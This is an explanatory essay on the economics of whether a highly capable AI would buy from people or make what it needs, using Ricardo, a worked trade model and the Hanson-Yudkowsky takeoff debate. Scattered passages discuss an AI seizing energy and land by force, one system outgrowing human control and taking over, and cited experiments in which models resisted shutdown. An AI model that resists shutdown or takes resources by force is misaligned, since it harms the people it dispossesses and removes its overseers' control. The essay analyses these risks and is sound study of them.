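# Would an AI Buy or Make What It Needs? Comparative Advantage, Markets and Takeoff

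## Comparative advantage and the choice between making and buying

Comparative advantage is an economic principle that explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. Economists developed it to explain trade between countries, but it applies equally to two people, two firms, or an AI system and the people around it. Writers on advanced AI invoke and dispute it when they ask whether an AI far more capable than anyone else would still buy things from others or would make whatever it needs.

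A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with fewer hours, or less of some other input, than another party needs. Opportunity cost is what a producer gives up by making one thing instead of its best alternative. A surgeon who spends an afternoon typing letters, for example, gives up an afternoon of surgery. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if its opportunity cost of making the good is lower than the other party's, so even the slower producer can have one. A surgeon who types faster than a secretary may therefore still do better to leave the typing to the secretary.

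David Ricardo gave the classic account of comparative advantage in 1817, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His chapter *On Foreign Trade* supposes that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some quantity of cloth and 120 men to make some quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at making both, but both countries can gain from trade. If the two quantities exchange one for one, Portugal can make wine and trade it for the cloth, which takes 80 men instead of 90, and England can make cloth and trade it for the wine, which takes 100 men instead of 120. A footnote applies the same reasoning to two workmen, one of whom is better at making hats by a fifth and at making shoes by a third. Ricardo concludes that both do better if this man makes only shoes and the other only hats. John Stuart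 Mill, in *Of the Laws of Interchange Between Nations*, credited Ricardo with the first exact explanation of what a nation gains by trade. Mill wrote that even careful thinkers before Ricardo had seen foreign trade mainly as an outlet for surplus goods.

### An AI that designs and a human who makes parts

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or 50 machine parts, and a human can make 1 design or 10 parts. The AI is a hundred times better at designing and five times better at making parts. But the AI gives up two designs for each part it makes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a design, so the human has the comparative advantage in parts.

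If they trade at one design per part, the AI can spend an hour designing and sell the result for 100 parts, when an hour of making parts would have yielded only 50. The human can spend an hour making parts and sell them for 10 designs, when an hour of designing would have yielded only 1. Supplying the AI's 100 parts takes ten human hours, so we can compare what each ends up with after one hour of AI work and ten hours of human work.

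| | Designs | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, half the hour on each task | 50 | 25 |
| Humans alone, half their time on each task | 5 | 50 |
| AI after designing all hour and selling 50 designs | 50 | 50 |
| Humans after making parts all the time and selling 50 parts | 50 | 50 |

Compared with making everything alone, the AI has twice the parts and the same number of designs, while the humans have ten times the designs and the same number of parts. These increases are the gains from trade.

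Any price between a tenth of a design and two designs per part benefits both sides. Above two designs, the AI would make its own parts, and below a tenth, the human would do better to make designs instead of parts. The price also determines the relative wage, meaning the number of human hours that one AI hour exchanges for. At one design per part, the relative wage is 10. Over the whole range it runs from 5, the factor by which the AI outperforms the human at parts, to 100, the factor by which it does so at designs. Where in that range it settles depends on how much each side has to sell and how much it wants to buy.

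The gain from trade can be small. The example assumes a generous twentyfold difference between the two opportunity costs. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, describes two imaginary countries whose opportunity costs are much closer. Freedonia gives up 2.25 hot dog buns for every hot dog it makes, and Sylvania gives up 1.5. Trade cuts the hours Freedonia needs for the same food from 26 to 25, and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. Freedonia, the more productive of the two, saves only about 4 per cent of its time, and would lose that saving if it spent an hour arranging the exchange.

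If the AI becomes a thousand times faster at both tasks, the opportunity costs don't change. The AI still gives up two designs to make a part, and the human gives up a tenth of one. But at the old price, an hour of the AI's designing would now buy 10,000 human hours of making parts. Unless people can supply that much labor, the AI must make most of its parts itself, even if it buys every part people offer. Comparative advantage therefore gives the AI a reason to trade but doesn't determine how much it will trade, which takes a model with many goods to work out.

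### What the example assumes

The arithmetic depends on four assumptions: each side keeps its own resources, capacity is fixed, exchange is free, and nobody can take anything by force. Much of the dispute about AI is over how long these assumptions would hold.

Ricardo recognised that his own example depended on resources staying where they were. If English capital and labour could move freely to Portugal, he wrote in *On Foreign Trade*, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would gain from making both the wine and the cloth there. This didn't happen, he explained, because owners feared for property out of their sight and were reluctant to leave home. An AI might have no such reluctance. It could buy or rent the workshop, land and electricity that the human now uses, and run them itself at five times the output. It might pay the human well for this property, but it would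 no longer be buying the human's work.

When an AI's capacity is fixed, an hour spent on parts is an hour lost to design. Ricardo's better workman could not copy himself to make the hats as well, but AI systems can be copied. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts this among the main differences between digital and human intelligence, and estimates that effective compute (the stock of chips, adjusted for better algorithms) grows roughly tenfold a year. A copy needs chip time that could be used for something else, so making parts still has an opportunity cost while compute is scarce. But once the AI can expand, the opportunity cost of a part is the compute, energy and machinery it must divert to build and run more capacity for making parts, which could be worth much less than two designs.

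The assumption that exchange is free routinely fails. Buyers have to find a seller, agree terms, check the quality and enforce the deal, and economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. Treating designs and parts as separate goods is also difficult, because much real work consists of steps that lead into one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models such sequences and proves that, however large a human's advantage on one step, there are costs for the neighbouring steps at which it is cheapest to give that step to the AI as well. The AI can therefore be given a task in which a human has the comparative advantage.

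Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a short example of why an AI might prefer force to trade. A human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the human used to make one. The AI therefore gains far more by seizing the energy than by trading, unless it would lose a lot by doing so. Yudkowsky similarly objects that the textbook arithmetic assumes the weaker party goes on existing. When cars arrived, horses kept whatever comparative advantage they had, but for many owners their work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

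### Make or buy, and who is buying

The AI faces a make-or-buy choice for each input. Making the input itself is in-house production, and making everything itself, with no trade, is autarky. Buying is better if the price plus the transaction costs is less than the opportunity cost of making the input. In the example, the AI gives up two designs to make a part and one to buy it, so it can lose up to one further design per part on searching, haggling and inspection before it should make its own. Economists have long used transaction costs to explain why firms exist.

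Choosing between making and buying assumes a boundary between the AI and its suppliers, which can be hard to draw. If one copy of a system designs a machine and a second copy builds it, it is unclear whether anyone has bought anything. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) address the same problem in liability law, where a court has to know which AI did the damage. They propose counting AIs by their goals, and illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If each twin is equally happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, they are in effect one agent, and will shift blame and property between themselves whenever that helps them.

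The same test works for trade. Copies that pursue one set of goals and pool their resources are a single producer, and what they make for each other is in-house production, even if they keep accounts. Copies with separate goals and budgets are buying and selling. "The AI" is whatever unit decides what to make and what to buy, whether that is one autonomous system, a group of copies acting as one, or a company that runs them. There is little evidence yet about which to expect. Arbel and colleagues point to an experiment by Palisade Research in which models that resisted being shut down resisted more when the prompt included a warning that no other copy existed. They take it as a hint that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, but the effect of a change in a prompt's wording is weak evidence for that.

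### Buying from anyone and buying from humans

People who argue from comparative advantage often conflate the claim that a very capable AI would buy from others with the claim that it would buy from humans. The difference is easy to miss in the example because the human is the only seller.

Suppose a second AI sells unlimited parts for a quarter of a design each. The first AI now gets 400 parts for an hour of designing, so it has even more reason to buy. The human has to match the new price, and an hour of making parts brings in 2.5 designs instead of 10. If the price falls to a tenth of a design, the human gains nothing by selling parts. Below that, the human should switch to designing and buy parts. That is still trade, but the first AI sells designs itself and has no use for another designer. The first AI continues to buy all its parts from outside, even after it no longer needs the human.

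Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sale of an Oreo to a billionaire for $77. The billionaire must both value the Oreo at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Human wages also have a floor, because people have to live on what they earn. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that mix human and AI workers, finds that humans can stay worth hiring even when AI outperforms them at their tasks, provided that their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of compute, and are at least what they could get elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that any wage will meet both conditions.

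### Takeoff, fast and slow, local and worldwide

How long any of these conditions lasts depends partly on the speed of AI progress. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people measure it in different ways. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with a slow one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the terms more loosely and counts a takeoff of some months as "hard", its word for fast.

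Other measures look at AI's effect on the economy or on research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be much faster than past growth, since *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) put the doubling time of the world economy over the previous century at about fifteen years. Tom Davidson, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) tracks progress from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In its simulations, the final stretch, after AI can do all AI research, sometimes took months and sometimes stalled until more compute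 became available. For the choice between making and buying, the useful distinction is between months and years, because suppliers need time to build what a growing AI would order.

The speed of a takeoff is separate from how widely the progress spreads. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, while in a worldwide one, many projects and their suppliers advance together. Yudkowsky argued for the local version, in which a single system soon outstrips everyone's capacity to control it. The economist Robin Hanson argued against it but thought that machine intelligence might make the economy double within months, so a takeoff can be both fast and worldwide. A large lead alone would not remove the reasons to buy, as the thousandfold improvement above shows. Those reasons depend more on whether the leading project could quickly build its own factories and whether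 anyone could stop it from taking other people's.

Hanson expects future software and factories to keep depending on the rest of the world, because specialisation across a whole economy produces so much more than a small unit can alone. On this view, an AI would buy most of what it uses. A rival view is that in a fast, local takeoff, the AI would outgrow its suppliers and bring production in-house by building better ones of its own. Armstrong and Yudkowsky argue that a sufficiently powerful AI with no regard for people would take resources instead of trading for them. Others think an AI would keep buying human work but might pay very little for it.

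## How much an AI would buy: a worked model

In a two-good model of comparative advantage, an AI that wants more parts than people can supply makes the rest itself. A part then trades for two designs, and the AI no longer gains by buying. The economist Alan Deardorff says that when two countries trade, either both specialise and both gain, or one makes both goods and that country neither gains nor loses.

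A real economy has many goods, and an AI could stop buying them one at a time. The standard model for this case is in Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson's *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model* (1977). They wrote it for two countries, but the algebra is the same for an AI and humanity.

### The dividing line

Suppose each good takes either a fixed number of AI hours or a fixed number of human hours to make. An AI hour can be any fixed amount of computing, such as one copy running for an hour. The AI's lead in a good is the human hours divided by the AI hours, so if a good takes a person 50 hours and the AI one hour, the lead is 50. Place all the goods on a line from 0 to 1, in order from the AI's largest lead to its smallest. Call a good's position z and the AI's lead in it A(z).

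The AI must choose whether to make or buy each good on the line. Suppose an hour of its work exchanges for 100 hours of human work. If the AI's lead in a good is 50, the people it pays will make twice as much as it could have made in that hour. If its lead is 200, they will make half as much. The AI should therefore make the goods in which its lead is above the relative wage and buy the rest. Because the goods are ordered by the AI's lead, a single point on the line separates the two groups, where the lead equals the relative wage.

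The relative wage depends in turn on where the line falls, because each side has to pay for what it buys with what it sells. Suppose the AI and humanity both spread their spending evenly over all goods. With the line at z, each spends a share z of its income on goods the AI makes and a share 1 − z on goods people make. Let h be the number of human hours available for every AI hour, and let w be the relative wage. For each hour it works, the AI earns w, measured in human hours, and spends (1 − z)w on human goods. Over the same period people earn h and spend zh on the AI's goods. The two amounts are equal when

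w = h·z/(1 − z)

If the AI makes a wider range of goods, people buy more from it and it buys less from them, so an hour of AI labour has to cost more for trade to balance. Wilson (1980), in *On the General Structure of Ricardian Models with a Continuum of Goods*, showed that models of this kind reduce to a simple exchange in which each trader sells its own labour for the other's, with the relative wage as the price.

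At the dividing line the relative wage also equals A(z), so the line solves

A(z) = h·z/(1 − z)

The left side falls as z rises, while the right side climbs from zero without limit. They therefore cross exactly once.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose A(z) = 1000 × 0.01^z. The AI then has an absolute advantage in every good. It is 1,000 times better than people at the good it does best, 100 times better at the middle one and 10 times better at the one it does worst.

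If there are 100 human hours for each AI hour, the line falls at z = 0.5, where both sides of the equation equal 100. The AI makes half of all goods and buys the other half. Other values of h need trial and error. With h at 10,000, the left side is 724 and the right side 753 at z = 0.07. At z = 0.068 they are 731 and 730, so the line falls at about 0.068. The AI then makes about 7 per cent of goods and buys 93 per cent. With h at 1, the line falls at about 0.932, where both sides are close to 13.7, and the AI buys about 7 per cent.

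To find what the AI gains, compare what an hour of its work obtains with and without trade. Alfaro (2023), in *International Trade*, a set of lecture notes, derives the formula. Trade makes no difference to the goods that the AI makes for itself. For a good it buys, an AI hour pays for w human hours, which produce w/A(z) times as much as the AI would have made in that hour. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios over all goods gives the logarithm of the overall gain:

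ln(gain) = the integral of ln(w/A(z)) over the goods the AI buys

In this example the integral is the area of a triangle. The ratio w/A(z) is 1 at the dividing line, and its logarithm rises in a straight line from there with a slope of ln 100. If s is the share of goods the AI buys, the area is ½ × s² × ln 100, which equals s² × ln 10. Trade therefore multiplies the AI's real income by 10 to the power s². If the AI buys half of all goods, that factor is 10 to the power 0.25, or about 1.8. By the same calculation for the goods people buy, trade multiplies human real income by 10 to the power (1 − s)².

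| Human hours per AI hour (h) | AI's total capacity as a multiple of humanity's, best good to worst | Relative wage | Share of goods the AI buys | AI's real income, relative to no trade | Human real income, relative to no trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 to 0.001 | 731 | 93% | 7.4 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 0.01 | 324 | 76% | 3.7 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 10 to 0.1 | 100 | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 to 1 | 31 | 24% | 1.15 | 3.7 |
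| 1 | 1,000 to 10 | 13.7 | 7% | 1.01 | 7.4 |

The second column, A(z) divided by h, compares how much of a good the AI and humanity could each make if they spent all their time on it. Unlike h, this ratio doesn't depend on what counts as an AI hour. In the top row, the AI is far better than people hour for hour, but it has so few hours that it could make only a tenth as much as humanity of even its best good. It buys 93 per cent of its goods because it is a small part of the economy. Anyone who uses comparative advantage to argue that a superintelligence would depend on human suppliers for most goods is assuming something like the top two rows.

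Present systems are probably above the top row. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI had enough computing hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. There are a few billion human workers, so this is about 1 per cent of humanity's capacity on those tasks and nothing on the others. This comparison is rough and covers only one company in late 2025.

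### Why the AI goes on buying

In the bottom row, the AI could outproduce all of humanity tenfold even in the good it is worst at making, and it still buys 7 per cent of what it uses. If it grows another tenfold, the share drops to just under 1 per cent. The share never reaches zero, because the AI buys the goods in which its lead is below the relative wage, and there are always some of these.

The share falls because people run out of hours to sell. People spend a share z of their income on the AI's goods, and because trade balances, they must spend the same share of their working time supplying the AI. They work 7 per cent of their hours for the AI in the top row and 93 per cent in the bottom row. As the AI grows, it buys a smaller part of what it uses and takes a larger part of what people make. Two people could easily disagree over whether an advanced AI would "still need" human work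 because they are thinking of different shares.

Restrepo's conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) seems to contradict this. He models trade with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough compute, and assumes that compute grows without bound. He uses "bottleneck work" to mean work that is essential to continued growth, such as producing energy. If the AI left any of this work entirely to people, whose numbers are fixed, their output would stand still while the AI's expanded, and the shortage would limit growth. The AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work.

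The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Restrepo's model, people can keep doing bottleneck work alongside the AI, so an AI that makes some of everything may still buy from them. In the continuum model of Dornbusch and his co-authors, each good is vanishingly small, so the AI can leave a thin slice of goods entirely to people however large it becomes. With a limited number of goods, it would eventually have to make some of the last good left to people, as it does with parts in the two-good example. In both models the human share of total income approaches zero. In the continuum model that share always equals the share of goods the AI buys, so in the table it falls from 93 to 7 per cent.

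The assumption that spending is spread evenly across goods is harder to defend, because an AI has no use for food or haircuts and may want mainly the things it is best at making. Suppose it spends only on the half of goods in which its lead is largest, while people still buy everything. At h = 100, it would then buy 23 per cent of what it uses, instead of 50 per cent. It would still buy something at any size, but its tastes, which nobody knows, can change the amount by a factor of two.

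### Becoming better and becoming bigger

How much the AI buys depends on its absolute advantage, although textbooks often say that only comparative advantage matters for trade. The textbooks are right about who should make what at a given relative wage. But if the AI becomes ten times as productive at everything, the left side of the equation becomes 10 × A(z). Dividing both sides by ten leaves A(z) on the left and replaces h with h/10 on the right. The dividing line therefore moves exactly as it would if the AI's productivity had stayed the same and it had ten times as many hours.

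In Dornbusch and colleagues' model, population growth lowers a country's income per head because its labour becomes less scarce, whereas a rise in its productivity increases income per head in both countries. This difference is important for workers but not for an AI that pools the output of all its copies. Starting from h = 100, a tenfold increase in either hours or ability raises the AI's total real income about 6.5-fold and cuts the share of goods it buys from 50 to 24 per cent.

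The share of goods the AI buys depends only on its size relative to everyone else. If its suppliers become more productive at the same pace as the AI, as they might in a worldwide takeoff, the share stays the same. In a local takeoff, the AI grows and its suppliers don't, so it moves down the table.

If a second AI has exactly the same pattern of strengths as the first, the two gain nothing by trading with each other. They compete to hire the same people, and their effect on the human wage is the same as that of one larger AI. A second AI with different strengths adds to the hours on the other side of the market, as the rival seller of parts did in the two-good example. The table includes no such AI, so its percentages are shares bought from humans.

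### Who gains as the AI grows

From the top of the table to the bottom, the AI's gain from trade shrinks from more than sevenfold to about 1 per cent, and the human gain grows by the same steps. *Two-Country Ricardian Model* (Lashkaripour, 2024) has a short proof, stated for countries, that people must benefit from the AI's growth. If the human wage is held fixed and the AI acquires more hours, the price of an AI hour falls. Goods that people still make cost the same, and goods that the AI already made become cheaper. Other goods move from human to AI production only because the AI can now sell them for less. No price rises and some fall, so an hour's pay buys more.

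In this example the human gain approaches tenfold but never reaches it. The limit is at a relative wage of 10, where buying the good it is worst at making costs the AI as much as making it. The AI is then indifferent between the two, and all the gains from trade go to people.

The AI's gain from trade can grow in amount even as it shrinks as a percentage. Take as one unit what the AI in the top row could make without trade. Its gain in that row is 6.4 units. If it grows by acquiring more hours, the gain rises to 27, 78 and 148 units in the next three rows, because the AI has many more hours to trade for human work. The rising price of human time then outweighs the extra hours, and the gain falls to 107 units in the bottom row and 21 after another tenfold growth. An AI well on its way to dwarfing the human economy could therefore still gain more from trade than it did when it was small, even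 though losing that trade would matter less to it.

How much the AI gains depends on how uneven its abilities are. Ethier (2007), in *The Greater the Differences, the Greater the Gains?*, points out that two pairs of countries can trade the same amount and benefit very differently. If h and the AI's middle lead both stay at 100 but its leads run only from 50 to 200, the AI still buys half of all goods, but it gains 19 per cent instead of 78. If its leads run from 1 to 10,000, it again buys half and more than triples its income. An AI with the same lead in everything would gain nothing. Ethier proves a general presumption that greater differences bring greater gains, with exceptions that include some cases where countries already specialise completely.

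The AI's gain also falls so steeply partly because of the formula for A(z), in which every good has a lead of at least 10. Models with a different pattern of leads can give a gentler decline. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* derives a formula, widely used with real trade data, that needs only the share of spending on home-made goods and a measure of how strongly trade responds to costs. When purchases are small, that formula makes the gain roughly proportional to the share bought, whereas here the gain is proportional to the square of the share. In both cases the gain shrinks as the AI buys less, but the figure of 1 per cent in the bottom row shouldn't be given much weight.

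### When part of each shipment is lost

The model so far has no trade costs. Dornbusch and colleagues add them by assuming that only a fraction g of everything shipped arrives. For an AI buying from people, the loss might represent parts that fail inspection or work that has to be redone because someone misread the order.

The AI now buys a good only if its lead in that good is below g times the relative wage, since it has to order more than it will receive. People buy a good from the AI only if its lead is above the relative wage divided by g. Each side makes the goods between these two limits for itself. Suppose half of every shipment is lost and h is 100. The relative wage is still 100, so the AI buys goods in which its lead is below 50, and people buy goods in which it is above 200. The AI then buys 35 per cent of goods.

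| Human hours per AI hour (h) | Share bought, nothing lost | Share bought, half lost | AI's gain, nothing lost | AI's gain, half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 67% | 7.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 100 | 50% | 35% | 78% | 33% |
| 1 | 7% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |

Trade continues at every size even when half of everything is lost in transit. It stops altogether only when the untraded band covers all the goods, which happens when g² is no more than A(1)/A(0), the AI's smallest lead divided by its largest. We square g because goods are lost twice in each exchange, once on what the AI sends out and once on what it gets back. With leads from 10 to 1,000, the ratio is 0.01, so trade stops when g falls to 0.1, meaning nine tenths of every shipment is lost.

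This condition doesn't depend on h or on the AI's general level of ability. An AI a million times better than people at producing its worst good and a hundred million times better at its best would stop trading at the same point. An AI whose advantage varied less across goods would stop much sooner. If its lead ranged from 50 to 200 times, losing half of each shipment would be enough to end trade.

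These results apply to costs that rise in proportion to the amount traded. A fixed cost, such as maintaining the courts, records and staff needed to deal with people at all, could exceed the AI's entire gain from trade. In the bottom row, any fixed cost above about 1 per cent of the AI's income would do so. As the AI grows beyond that row, the largest fixed cost it would tolerate shrinks, even in absolute terms.

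### What the model leaves out

Hours are the only input in this model, but real workers also need land, energy and materials, which an AI may want too. This is the weak point in the result that people gain as the AI grows. Restrepo also finds that workers as a group end up better paid than before AGI. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and work as they used to, so they would not accept less than they could earn there. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce inputs. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because the owners of these inputs would receive higher rents.

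Others are less confident. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes a warning by the economics writer Noah Smith that owners of AI might bid up energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. In the table, the human gain from trade is always less than tenfold, so people would end up worse off than without the AI if losing land and energy cut what they could make in an hour to a tenth, even though they might still be selling the AI almost all their working time. The view that an AI would keep buying human work but pay very little for it rests mainly on this loss of land and energy, which the model leaves out.

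Like the two-good example, the model assumes that no one uses force. In the bottom row, trade adds only 1 per cent to the AI's income, so the prospect of losing that trade would do little to deter it from seizing what it wants. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* compares AI with European settlers in North America, who bought some land from native tribes but, in the commenter's judgement, took far more.

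The number of AI hours is fixed too. Dornbusch and colleagues can compare a small trader with a large one, but their model doesn't explain how a small trader becomes a large one. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes artificial labour as working like labour but accumulating like capital, since its owners can reproduce it. An AI that reinvests its income in more capacity would move down the table. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. A single AI growing at that rate would move from the top row to the bottom in about six years.

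An AI could also choose where to improve. It buys the goods in which its lead is smallest, so it has a reason to work on those. If it raised its lead in its worst good from 10 to 100 and kept its lead of 1,000 in its best, then at h = 100 the share it buys would fall from 50 to 32 per cent and its gain from 78 to 13 per cent. The basic 1977 model takes each side's abilities as given, but Taylor's *'Quality ladders' and Ricardian Trade* extends it to let research change what each country is good at. The view that a fast takeoff would bring production in-house depends on the AI being able to expand and improve faster than its suppliers.

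The model also leaves out gains from specialisation and scale, which would favour buying. It assumes that the hours needed to make a good don't depend on how much of it anyone makes, so a workshop making ten parts is as efficient as an industry making ten million. If producers instead get better by specialising and serving a large market, an AI that tried to make everything would lose more than the table shows. Hanson's argument that an AI would buy most of what it uses depends on these gains.

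## The case that an AI would buy most of what it uses

Producers usually get better at making something by making a lot of it. The worked model above ignores this, but the best argument that an AI would buy most of what it uses starts from it. Hanson gives the argument in *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he wrote in 1999 and revised in 2001. He covers several technologies besides AI, and complains that forecasters tend to imagine machines and communities that need far less from the rest of the world than today's do.

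### Why producers who trade stay ahead

Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Since then, towns, regions and countries have specialised in particular goods and bought the rest. Moving goods and parts around the world is expensive, but Hanson argues that the gains from specialising far exceed the cost, partly because specialists who work close together improve much faster. He suspects people underrate these gains because human minds evolved in small tribes that supplied themselves.

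Hanson agrees that technology makes small, isolated units more capable, but it also makes connected ones more capable, and they start well ahead. Suppose a new machine halves an AI's cost of making its own chips. If chip companies can buy the same machine, their costs fall too, and an AI that did better to buy chips before will probably still do better to buy them. An AI would have to gain by supplying itself, not just be able to do it. Hanson points out that hardly anyone wants a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea, though either would be easier to build than one in space.

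One of Hanson's examples is the nanofactory, a machine about the size of a refrigerator that the engineer Eric Drexler imagined. It would build almost any consumer product from a design and a few standard chemicals, and could also build copies of itself. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and the physical equipment for it at about 5 per cent. Control over individual atoms would make the equipment cheap, but to cut most of the other manufacturing costs, a single device would have to automate all of production, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would take AI far more advanced than any that existed. That is a good reason to doubt that nanofactories will arrive before advanced AI, but a weak reason to doubt that an advanced AI could build them.

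Hanson also doubted that anyone would soon build human-level AI. Small pieces of software are cheap to copy but work only in the setting they were written for, while human workers are expensive but adaptable. A program with a person's general knowledge would be both cheap to copy and adaptable, but he expected software as a whole to become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a person in conversation. This forecast has turned out badly. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay that disputes the whole economic approach to AI, observes that the leading general models are also the best at nearly every task AI can do, and that specialised systems tend to lose any lead within months.

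Hanson uses "local singularity" to mean a takeoff so sudden that one small group grows big enough to take over everything. He objects that innovations in one place depend on advances everywhere else. Chips get harder to shrink, for example, but a richer world can afford to spend more on shrinking them. In the past, small regions cut off from the others grew more slowly. To take off alone, a group would need a technology that was powerful enough to dominate the world and whose progress depended on nothing outside the group. Hanson wrote that the world had never seen such a technology. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether AI research could become one.

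### UberTool, the firm that keeps its tools to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson opened with a thought experiment about an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help improve other tools, and these can form loops, as when better computers help engineers design better computers. UberTool has found a set of tools with unusually strong loops. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, selling a few minor patents along the way, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

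For a real example, Hanson turned to Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who came closer to trying it than anyone else he knew of. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. It had a long head start with some of the most valuable tools of the century. Yet, as Hanson recounts in the post *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made its members radically more productive, even at improving tools.

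Hanson doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate among a large community of people who build and use the tools. A firm that sells its tools and buys other people's belongs to that community. UberTool has cut itself off from much of it, so Hanson expects it to fall behind. However, Engelbart is only one case, and his tools left people to do the thinking. Yudkowsky replied that this made Engelbart a very poor comparison for a self-improving AI.

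Later in the debate, Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the detailed knowledge it contains). If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards that let them use each other's content, then AI as a whole could improve very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A project working alone would have to find one big improvement in architecture after another. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. Elsewhere he assumed that an AI able to take over the world would need roughly ten billion times one person's capacity, or about 33 doublings. He put the chance of a single AI suddenly going from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and understood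 Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

The history of AI since then supports part of this. Today's leading models learned from more human writing than any loner could have produced. *Your Left Brain* also says that AI companies quickly absorb each other's innovations, though its conclusions are otherwise the opposite of Hanson's. But the companies could collect most of their content from the internet, without the trade between AI systems that Hanson had expected.

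The blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states that an AI would forgo trade only if self-improvement were its fastest way to progress. If it could improve faster by trading, its progress would remain tied to that of the wider economy. Suppose a project does 1 per cent of the world's AI research and makes full use of the other 99 per cent. If it stops learning from the others, it must become a hundred times as productive to keep up its old pace.

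A project can avoid this penalty by keeping its own discoveries secret while still reading what others publish and buying what they sell. According to the same post, a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, but the leader could gain a substantial advantage if they keep them secret. Hanson expects leaks and shared standards to limit this advantage. He also argues that when firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Even if he is wrong and a secretive project gets far ahead, it could still buy its chips, electricity and buildings from other people. His argument that an AI would buy most things is therefore safer than his argument that no AI would get far ahead of the rest.

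### Smith's reason to trade and Ricardo's

Hanson's argument owes more to Adam Smith than to Ricardo. Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a workshop where ten men divided the steps of pin-making and produced about 48,000 pins a day. He thought none of them could have made twenty a day alone. Smith explained that a worker who repeats one task gets quicker at it, loses no time changing tasks, and is more likely to think of a machine that would help. The men don't need different talents to gain in these ways, whereas Ricardo's argument applies only if one side has a lower opportunity cost before trade begins.

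Two identical AIs with separate budgets could therefore gain by trading. Suppose each has 100 hours and wants equal numbers of designs and parts. Each must spend 20 hours preparing before it can make any designs, and another 20 before it can make any parts. Each design or part then takes an hour to make. An AI that makes both has 60 hours left after preparing, enough for 30 designs and 30 parts. If one AI prepares only for designs and the other only for parts, each makes 80 of its own good. They swap 40 and finish with 40 of each, a third more than they would have had working alone. The worked model has no preparation time, so two identical AIs would gain nothing by trading in it.

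The gain from trade depends on how large each AI is. With 1,000 hours instead of 100, an AI that makes both goods gets 480 of each, and one that specialises and trades gets 490. Trade now adds only 2 per cent, because the 20 hours of preparation it saves are a small share of the AI's time. But a modern economy makes far more than two goods. If an AI had a million hours and needed 10,000 different goods, preparing to make them all would take a fifth of its time. It would have to be much larger still for that preparation to take only a small share.

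In the worked model, a growing AI bought a smaller share because people ran out of hours to sell. Here it has less reason to buy because it can do everything at an efficient scale by itself.

Smith's pin-makers all worked for one employer. They divided their labour without buying anything from each other, and an AI with a million copies could do the same by giving each copy a trade. Smith's argument shows that specialists would do the work, but not that they would have different owners. The AI would have reason to buy from others only if outside suppliers could do something it can't yet match, such as produce on a larger scale, or if buying were cheaper than managing its own specialists, as some theories of the firm suggest it can be.

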